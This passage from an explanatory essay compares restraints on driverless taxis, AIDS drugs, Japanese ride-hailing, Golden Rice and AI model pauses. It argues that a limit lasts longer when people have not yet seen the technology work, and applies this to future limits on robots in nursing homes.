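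People who might have used GPT-6.1 Astra also lost something when it was shelved, but few of them could say what. A patient, for example, cannot know whether the model would have helped a scientist find a treatment for her illness.

### What separates the limits that lasted

| Case | Who lost | Did they know? | Were they organised? | Did the restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Waymo; blind, disabled and older riders | Yes, mostly from other cities | Waymo and blind people's groups were | So far in Boston and New York |
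| AIDS drugs | Patients | Yes | Very well | Only in part; large exceptions by 1992 |
| Ride-hailing in Japan | Ride-hailing firms; older rural people; tourists | In part | The firms were | For decades, then a partial opening |
| Golden Rice | Families short of vitamin A | Rarely | No | Yes, apart from 2021 to 2024 in the Philippines |
| AI pauses | AI companies; people waiting for new models | The companies did | The companies were | Weeks in August; longer for some steps in September |

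The size of the loss does not explain when restraint held and when it gave way. A child who goes blind from a lack of vitamin A loses far more than a commuter who waits for a taxi in Tokyo, yet the commuter got relief and most of the children did not. Organisation explains more, since AIDS patients were organised and poor rice-eating families were not. But it does not explain every case, because Waymo has money, lobbyists and sympathetic allies and still has not opened in Boston.

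The clearest difference between the cases where restraint held and those where it gave way is whether people already had the technology, or had seen it work for someone like them, when the restraint began to hurt. Indian farmers were already growing GM cotton and kept it, while Golden Rice reached very few households. Unions have kept driverless taxis out of Boston but have not removed them from San Francisco. People with AIDS knew patients whom AZT had kept alive. In Japan, the pressure became hard to resist when city residents could no longer get the taxis they were used to.

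This may be partly because people fight harder to keep something than to get it. The law also favours what already exists. A union can keep a new machine out by blocking one bill, but to remove a machine that people already use, it has to win a vote or persuade a regulator, and its opponents then include the users.

The rule has exceptions. An organised group that earns its living from a limit can keep it in place for years after others have seen what they are missing, as Japan's taxi companies did. Blind people in Boston know that driverless taxis work elsewhere, but that has not been enough to overcome opposition from 70,000 drivers protecting their jobs. The AI pauses fit the rule least well, because the companies knew what their models could do and stopped anyway, though the first pause ended before most of their customers would have noticed it.

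Five cases cannot prove a rule, and some of the comparisons have other explanations. California's regulators had welcomed driverless cars for years, so Waymo might have survived there even if hardly anyone had ridden in its cars. The cotton farmers also had a crop to sell, which gave them more political leverage than hungry children have. Still, the pattern suggests that when a limit on robots begins could matter more than how much harm it does. A limit that began before nursing homes had humanoids would resemble the limits on Golden Rice, and might last even if it did a great deal of harm.
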